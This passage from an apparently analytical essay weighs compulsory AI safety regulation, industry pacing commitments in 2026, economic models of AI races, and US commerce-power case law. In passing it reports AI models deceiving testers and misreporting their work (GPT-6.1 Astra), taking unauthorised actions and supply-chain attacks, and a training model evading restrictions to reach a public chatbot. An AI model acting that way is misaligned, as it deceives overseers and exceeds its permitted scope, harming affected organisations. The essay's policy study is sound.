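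The developer in this example also wouldn't buy full insurance voluntarily. Going without costs it an expected $100 million a year, while insurance and the precaution together cost $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that the law require insurance for catastrophic risks. The insurer would choose the precautions, but the proposal still relies on compulsion.

Insurance could also pay for safety research that rivals can copy, which Trout says is underfunded partly because most of the cost comes up front. In the earlier example, none of five equal developers would pay $30 million for a test that saved it $20 million. One insurer covering all five would save $100 million in claims, so it would pay for the test. Five competing insurers would each save only $20 million, so none of them would. Partly for this reason, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers.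 He would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, since a developer that insures itself has transferred no risk.

The proposal depends on the insurer being good at judging risks that have never materialised. Sceptics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or accepted box-ticking exercises as evidence of safety. A single insurer wouldn't need to undercut rivals, but if it misjudged a risk, it would have no competitor to correct the mistake. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund his research.

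### The test of autumn 2026

In 2026 the leading developers had an unusually good opportunity to show what they could do voluntarily, but at first they disagreed about it. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments must set the rules instead of "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

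After the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's discovery of its own break-ins, OpenAI paused part of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Both companies agreed to an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Fortune (2026).

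On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as an employee would have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
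3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei argued that companies should work on common standards while legislators debated, because laws take time.

His rivals responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and made the only commitment that anyone could later check, promising to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*.

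President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord does not limit the pace of development, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and decide what that evaluator examines.

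Anthropic has done the most to turn its promises into action. It let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model*, Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough. Amodei called the delay a substantial concession because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

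OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It has also begun giving outside evaluators access, but the AI blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given them the full access an employee would have, partly because both companies want to protect their intellectual property.

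The delay is hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing documents, citing the need to protect the model from theft. This earlier disclosure weakens the idea that the November announcement was a new sacrifice, but it makes the delay more believable, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The voluntary safety measure is therefore credible partly because of compulsory disclosure rules.

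These steps are real, but each company took them separately. Some began before Amodei's essay, in response to the summer's incidents, so his call can't have prompted those. The most ambitious part of his plan was a common limit on the pace of AI development, and neither the accord nor any of these measures sets one.

### Who can leave, and who never joined

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measures are as voluntary as the accord, so Anthropic can resume training and OpenAI can remove its evaluators at any time. A company might also secretly break its public promise, because rivals can't easily see inside one another's laboratories. Embedded evaluators could make cheating easier to detect, but only if they can report their findings without the company's permission.

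The agreements also cover different sets of companies. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but their leaders attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. xAI and Nvidia signed it but were not on Felstead's list of Forum members. A new developer could stay out of both, and would gain customers if the members became slower or more cautious.

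Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race when he made them and would already have the tests and audits that its rivals would need to adopt. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He adds that an evaluator who works beside much better-paid Anthropic employees may want a job there, and that if Anthropic pays the evaluator, the arrangement starts to look like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

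The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises similar doubts about particular evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluation was biased, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed did little to help a company calling for a slowdown. But a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace one whose findings it dislikes, while a bank can't replace its government supervisors.

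### Can companies race to the top?

Amodei (2026) responds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

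The events of September fit this account fairly well. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators the same day, and the White House accord soon extended a weaker version to four other companies. But OpenAI had just suffered the breach that prompted Amodei's essay and already had its own reasons to let outsiders in. Recruiting also encourages some practices more than others. Engineers may prefer a company that publishes its risk reports, but it is less clear that they will prefer one that falls behind its rivals.

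Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June may be the best evidence that a company will voluntarily give up a large advantage. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. The decision shows that the race to the bottom is not inevitable, though a leader can hold back more easily than a company that is already behind.

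Amodei has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. His November essay outlines the legislation he wants. He values voluntary measures mainly because companies can start them sooner. Anthropic's evaluators were at work by November 2026, while the only state requirement for outside audits, in Illinois, does not begin until January 2028.

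## Does competition make AI developers take too much risk?

Supporters of compulsory federal standards often argue that rivalry makes even well-meaning developers take risks they would avoid if they could all decide together. Economists have modelled this claim in several ways, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence to compare with the models.

### A game between two developers

Two developers each choose whether to build their next model fast or carefully. The market is worth 10, and if both make the same choice, each can expect 5. If only one goes fast, it can expect 8 and its careful rival 2. Each decision to go fast adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each firm 10, so it lowers each firm's expected payoff by 1.

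| | The rival is careful | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm is careful** | 5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| **This firm goes fast** | 8 − 1 = 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The entries are this firm's expected payoff. A firm that speeds up gains 3 from the market and loses 1 in expected damage, so going fast is better by 2 whatever the rival does. It also reduces the rival's payoff by 4. Both firms therefore go fast and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful.

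An expected penalty of more than 2 for going fast makes it the worse choice in both columns. A regulator that catches only one offender in four would have to set the penalty above 8. If the 10 stood for $10 billion, the expected penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, but the largest fine in the three state frontier laws is $3 million per violation.

The firms race only because a disaster would cost them fairly little and being first would earn them a lot. If a disaster cost each firm more than 30 instead of 10, a firm would lose more than it gained by going fast, and both would be careful without any law. Both would also be careful if a lone fast firm could expect to earn only 5.5 from the market instead of 8.

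The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. If a disaster did 500 of harm to the public, each decision to go fast would add 50 of expected harm, and neither firm would count it. Rivalry can make the firms worse off by their own standards, which is a collective-action problem between developers. Neglect of outsiders is a separate problem, because firms may ignore harm to the public even when they have no rival.

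### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race that researchers still cite. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

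A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

When teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly:

- For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se.
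- With n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases.

The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because cutting corners wins fewer races when skill matters more.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

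| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, information makes the race more dangerous because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. This is weaker evidence against the state disclosure laws, because the safety plans and risk summaries they require reveal less about who is ahead. The teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond if they learn that a rival has cheated.

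High enmity is the assumption that matters most. With the same range of skill, five teams that know nothing about anyone's skill would take no risk if enmity were 0.4 or less. An enmity near 1 is a strong assumption for firms that share a country and many of the same investors. The assumption would be more realistic for a company that expected to go bankrupt if it lost the race, because its owners can't lose more than their stake.

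### Does the size of the catastrophe deter anyone?

Raising the cost of disaster eventually made both firms careful in the two-developer game. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in another kind of race it would make no difference. Two rivals can each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the AI works and is worth V to whoever deployed it, and otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

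- Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose an AI is worth 40 to whichever rival deploys it first, and deploying it costs 10. It has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 200. The rival that deploys first expects to lose 18 (32 − 40 − 10 = −18), but it would expect to lose 40 if it let the other deploy, so both rush to deploy. Tan calls the range of AI values for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 112.5, so deployment becomes an expected loss at more values of the AI, but the rivals still deploy.

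But neither rival would lose anything if neither deployed. Tan leaves out that possibility because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will deploy. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a firm that held back lowered the chance of disaster for everyone. So whether the prospect of catastrophe deters a developer depends on whether it believes holding back would make the world safer or only change who causes the disaster.

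A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, includes the case in which nobody builds. Let winning be worth W, a catastrophe cost D and its probability be q. A side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than nothing when

q > W / (W + D).

If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters would rather catch a stag together than a rabbit alone, but each will go after the rabbit if he doubts that the other will stay. Both pausing and both building are then stable, and assurance that the other side will pause matters more than the threat of a penalty.

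The essay's threshold for pausing depends on how the people in charge value the outcomes. One reader replied that an executive who expects advanced AI to save him from ageing and death may place almost unlimited value on winning. The chance of catastrophe would then have to be far higher before pausing looked better to him.

Tan's response to a similar model, published by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in 2025, is that it describes choices made before a race begins. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the race can still be stopped. In September 2026 the leading developers publicly supported a slower pace, which is hard to reconcile with the view that everyone regards a rival's next step as inevitable.

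In Tan's model, a developer that believes its AI is safer than its rival's would also deploy first even if its AI had no commercial value. If it thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance, deploying first lowers the expected cost of catastrophe by 10 (5 per cent of the catastrophe's cost of 200), which is enough to offset the cost of deployment. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Both rivals may believe that they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

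The model's remedies work by changing the developers' incentives. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 44 per cent of the prize would stop both sides from deploying too early. Charging twice D to whoever causes a catastrophe would have the same effect, but no company could pay that if D meant global ruin.

### When firms can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and can watch each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. There is no danger while the most advanced model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

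In the model, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves. Each firm can race at top speed, set to 1, or pace, advancing only as fast as safety research does, at speed g. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm paces while its rival always races, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α than if it raced too. These two amounts divide the average hazard that racing firms face into three bands.

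The table uses the paper's illustrative values, α = 2 and β = 1.

| Hazard if safety research moves at half of top speed | Hazard if it moves at nine-tenths of top speed | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Above 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety research favours pacing because a firm then gives up less growth by waiting for it.

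In the middle band, both firms prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is a coordination problem like the stag hunt, and a believable agreement could solve it. In the high band, the firms' fear of losing their own profits rules out an endless race. In the low band, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no collective-action problem between themselves. The hazard could still be much too large for the public, because the firms in the model lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Compulsion is therefore easiest to justify in the low band, where a voluntary agreement to pace would not be in the firms' interest.

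The conclusions depend on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. If a firm learns about a rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a rival that races can build a lead before anyone responds. With safety research moving at half of top speed, a firm that raced undetected for a year would gain a lead of six months' work. In the middle band, pacing can survive a short delay in detection but not a long one, at least if the hazard never rises too far. Rivals watching only for releases would have missed the OpenAI prototype behind the July breach. Fudenberg and Koh think embedded evaluators could help by tracking internal progress.

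Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but here it makes restraint possible because firms can react to what they learn. A single look at a close rival can frighten a team into cutting corners, while continuous monitoring lets each firm hold back because it would soon detect cheating. This favours a federal law that requires regular reporting on internal models over one that requires occasional disclosures at release.

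Pacing depends on the starting point, though. If AI models are already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose so much by waiting for the research to catch up that it keeps racing. The theoretical model also has only two firms and treats the speed of safety research as fixed, although developers can hire more safety researchers.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

None of these models measures how large the effect is. Gan (2026) tries to estimate it for three laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research, and research to make its AI more capable. The share for safety research is fixed at 5 per cent. The race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory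 destroys the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

Gan takes the starting scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three laboratories followed the common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the race would last 69 months and have a 6 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

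The model explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole race. A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it cuts this total by about 8.3 percentage points:

- **Discounting, 0.25 points.** Money that arrives later is worth less. This is the only part that would remain under a common rule.
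- **Hazard externality, 0.50 points.** Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it demands three times as large a reduction.
- **Contest, 7.5 points.** A laboratory that delays gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

Gan inferred the contest figure rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, calculated what would make them do so at a 75 per cent risk, and attributed to the contest whatever the other two causes could not explain. The same behaviour would make sense if the laboratories thought the danger was much smaller. In the model, once the full-speed risk falls below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make laboratories race that hard without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk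 at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, which ought to be more dangerous than the average future. Even so, using the model to blame rivalry requires accepting a high estimate of the danger.

The share of the extra risk attributed to competition also depends on the order in which one removes the causes, because the causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to every other reason to move fast, including competition.

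| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk under a common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| **Cut in hazard needed for a month's delay** | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| **Contest's share of the extra risk, removing it first** | 91% | 69% |
| **Contest's share, removing the hazard externality first** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of the two orders** | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, rivalry over the prize explains less than half of the problem on average. The rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others. Sharing the prize would reduce the rivalry, but each laboratory would still take only a third of the danger into account.

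In the model, if one laboratory almost stopped capability research, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Anthropic's delayed training run is a much smaller step, and the model predicts almost no response from rivals to small steps.

Compulsory safety spending reduces risk more than one company's restraint does, but rivals offset part of the reduction. If a law made every laboratory devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, each would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. The risk would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also governed speed. No real company could stop serving customers, so the actual response would be smaller, but some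 shift toward capability research is plausible. Most of what American legislators have proposed or enacted consists of audits and safety plans, which don't limit speed.

The common rule is also more extreme than anything Congress is likely to pass, because it would cut capability research to less than a tenth of 1 per cent of computing power. If the rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 per cent. The calculation counts only the laboratories' payoffs, so it leaves out the benefits customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Each laboratory also picks one research share for the whole race and can't react to its rivals, which rules out the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found.

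### Whether fewer developers would be safer

A costly federal standard might leave fewer companies at the frontier. In most race models, having fewer competitors is an advantage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and the AI it builds is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

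Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that drops out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but here it applies only in a crowded market.

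Extra resources always lead firms to develop the AI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources also make the AI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AI less safe in a market with only a few developers.

Gan's figures also show risk rising with the number of laboratories. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. The winner of a larger race is then more likely to be so skilled that it has no need to cut corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 4, their formula gives a 4.7 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. The improvement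 is small and the race is already safe, so the exception does little to weaken the general result.

These models don't make a case for monopoly, because they leave out the prices customers pay when there are few suppliers and what a single company might do with so much power. But they are relevant to the suspicion that leading firms ask for regulation only to keep rivals out. UChicago Harris notes that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm hoping to exclude competitors would ask for the same rules, and so would a firm with both motives. The content of the rules a company supports is therefore better evidence of its motives than the support itself, especially whether smaller developers could afford to comply.

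### What developers have promised to do if rivals cut corners

Some companies have planned for competitive pressure in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

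Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. The company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, arguing that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It also committed to pressing the US government for regulation if that happened.

Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles Tan's, since a company has less reason to hold back if it expects someone else to cause the catastrophe anyway. The clauses are good evidence that both companies expected competition to strain their commitments, but not that either gave way, and their conditions would make it difficult to retreat quietly. OpenAI's charter calls for the opposite response, helping a safety-conscious rival, because the company feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead).

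Such a clause matters more now that states enforce the frameworks. A developer whose framework allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival could probably do so legally, as long as it published the change and its reasons. One careless developer could then lower the standard that the state enforces against the others. A federal minimum that applied regardless of what rivals did would prevent this.

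### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, had sometimes misreported what it had done, and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

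According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised. It held back the release the day before its annual developer conference, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

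The two-developer game predicts that a firm in OpenAI's position would go ahead, so the company's decision not to is a counterexample to any claim that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI gave up only weeks of sales of one model, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it could keep selling its previous model in the meantime. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept a small loss for the sake of caution, but it leaves open what a developer would do if a delay threatened its place among the leaders.

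Customers would also notice these faults. A business that pays for an AI agent doesn't want it to exceed its instructions or misreport its work, and Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Trout argues that markets discipline companies well for accidents that hurt their own customers, but much less for catastrophes that hurt other people. This fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2026, when it withheld a product that might have annoyed or harmed its customers but took less care with the July prototype, which harmed another company.

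A second comparison supports this. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, Mint reports. Such attacks tamper with software that many organisations rely on, so most of the victims would not be OpenAI's customers. The institute ran only simulations, and a handful of cases at one company can't establish a general rule. Still, the pattern suggests that customer pressure does least to reduce harms to people who aren't customers, which are the harms most relevant to the spillover argument.

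Reputation can protect outsiders too. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to be offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions, although no customer had complained. The company was much more careful than it had been before the July breach. But by then it had spent two months under public scrutiny, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Felstead notes that companies have a profit motive for safety if customers demand it or they fear costly regulation. OpenAI faced both kinds of pressure, so we can't tell from its caution in September what it would do without the threat of regulation.

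AI companies also partly share a reputation. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole industry's reputation. The developer that causes such an accident bears only part of the loss, so each developer has too little reason to prevent one. Because they share the loss, developers also have an interest in their rivals' safety, which may be why Amodei quickly won public support in September.

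### What the record can't settle

Evidence that developers are careless is easier to find than evidence that competition makes them careless. OpenAI's failure to protect its July test could have come from a rush to beat competitors, but a company with no competitors might have made the same mistake. Tan cites the resignations of OpenAI safety researchers in 2024, and the closure of the team they had worked on, as signs that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. The researchers were well placed to judge, and some of them blamed commercial deadlines, but investors can impose such deadlines even on a company without rivals.

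The evidence against a race is no more reliable than the evidence for one. Developers announce the models they hold back, which makes them look responsible, but they have no reason to announce that they cut a test short. The public record therefore probably overstates how often they choose caution.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos gives some evidence about the value of being first. The company probably gave up much of its lead, yet Karpf still described it as ahead in September. In a winner-takes-all race, giving up that lead would have been ruinous. The market of 2026 looks more like Gan's contest, in which a head start improves a company's chances without deciding the outcome. Restraint therefore hurts a company's position less than Tan's model implies, at least for now. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially, a lead of a few months could become much harder to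 close, and today's evidence about what companies lose by waiting would be out of date.

A more direct study would compare how long developers test their models with how close their rivals are to a release. If rivalry erodes safety, testing should get shorter when a competitor is about to launch. Outsiders can't make that comparison now because developers choose what to disclose about their testing. If a federal law required them to publish the start and end dates of their testing and the number of people who worked on it, Congress would soon know much more about how much rivalry reduces safety.

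## What changes when the regulated actors are firms and not individuals

A law that made developers publish their testing dates would bind a handful of companies. Governments have also compelled individuals on the ground that their choices can harm others, but courts have not always allowed it. In 1905 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts fine a man who refused a smallpox vaccination. In 2012 it held that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, although uninsured patients left others paying their hospital bills. Companies differ from the people in those cases, but not every difference makes them better targets for compulsion.

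### Who bears the burden

Vaccination laws require people to accept an injection, and other laws make people act against their conscience or give up their livelihood. A company has no body or conscience, so the complaint that Congress is forcing OpenAI to run three more months of tests carries moral weight only if it amounts to a complaint on behalf of particular people.

Opponents of compulsion reply that forcing a firm to act also forces the people behind it. In a brief against a federal reporting law, West Virginia and 24 other states quote the Supreme Court's description of a corporation as "simply a form of organization used by human beings to achieve desired ends". The quotation comes from a 2014 case about Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops whose owners objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives for their staff. The Court sided with the company because forcing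 it to pay meant forcing the family that owned it.

That reasoning is less persuasive for a large AI developer. A safety test would not violate any belief shared by its many investors, who mainly stand to lose money. They also benefit from limited liability, so they can lose no more than the price of their shares even if the company causes a catastrophe. It is reasonable to attach conditions to this privilege because it could leave victims without compensation. Engineers might lose a project or even a job, which is a more personal burden.

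The burdens of regulating firms are hardest to dismiss when they fall on users. Suppose a testing rule costs a developer $300 million a year, and the developer passes all of it on to 100 million customers. Each customer pays $3 more a year. But if the rule also delays a model by six months, and that model would have helped doctors diagnose a rare disease, a few patients suffer a serious loss that can't be spread across the other customers. These losses have to be weighed against the harm an accident would do to bystanders' health and livelihoods.

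The moral difference between regulating firms and regulating individuals strengthens the case for compulsory reporting and testing, where the burden is mostly financial. It does much less to justify a rule that holds back a useful model. The difference also depends on the firm's size, since a rule on a plumber's one-person company is in practice a rule on the plumber.

### Regulating activity and compelling it

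In 2012 the government defended the health insurance requirement with a spillover argument. Hospitals have to treat people who can't pay, so they recover the cost from insurers, who then raise everyone's premiums. Congress put the effect at more than $1,000 a year for the average family. In Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)*, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that decisions not to buy insurance could affect interstate commerce. But he objected that the power to regulate commerce "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated", and that most people without insurance were not engaged in any, unlike the farmer who lost the 1942 wheat case, who was growing wheat. He pointed out that people with bad diets also raise other people's medical costs, so on the government's reasoning Congress could order everyone to buy vegetables.

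The ruling leaves governments other ways to compel individuals. Roberts upheld the insurance requirement as a tax that people could pay instead of buying insurance. He also wrote that the power to regulate individuals apart from their activities belongs to the states.

No other justice joined Roberts's section on the commerce power, although the four dissenters reached the same conclusion in their own opinion. A post on the Marquette Law School website noted considerable debate about whether the limit was therefore binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* (2021) treats it as binding.

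Frontier developers fall well outside the limit. A company that trains a model for sale buys chips and electricity, hires staff and signs up customers in every state. A federal rule would govern how it does something it has already chosen to do, and it could avoid the rule by not training such models. The compulsory insurance that Trout proposes for developers differs from the 2012 requirement because it would be a condition of running a dangerous business, like the insurance that operators of American nuclear plants must carry.

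A harder case is a company that has stopped training and selling models but keeps a dangerous one on its servers. Congress might want to require the company to protect the model from theft, and it may have the power to do so. The Supreme Court decided in 1995 that having a gun near a school is not economic activity, but the Congressional Research Service also describes an appeals court decision that storing industrial waste is. A model left over from a commercial project seems closer to the stored waste, since both are left over from business activity.

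For developers, then, the difference between activity and inactivity removes an obstacle to compulsion. It supplies no reason to compel them.

### The Corporate Transparency Act cases

A recent dispute tested how far the 2012 ruling protects companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 requires most small companies to tell the Treasury who owns or controls them, so that criminals can't hide behind shell companies. It exempts companies with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales. Texas Top Cop Shop and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear their case. Their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* cites official estimates that the Act would cover 32.6 million existing companies and cost $22.7 billion in its first full year.

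The challengers argued that the Act regulates companies merely for existing, because a company has to report once somebody files papers to create it, whether or not it ever does business. They compared owning a company to owning a wallet. A federal district court in Texas found the Act probably unconstitutional in December 2024 and blocked it, but the Supreme Court lifted the block a month later while the case continued.

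The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected the same argument on 16 December 2025 in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Brasher (2025) wrote that corporations and similar entities are "commercial by their very nature". He reasoned that the Act does not touch state rules on how to form a company and governs only what the company must do afterwards. He added that Congress could rationally conclude that anonymous companies, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce. He distinguished the 2012 insurance case because the Act applies to active businesses and exempts inactive ones.

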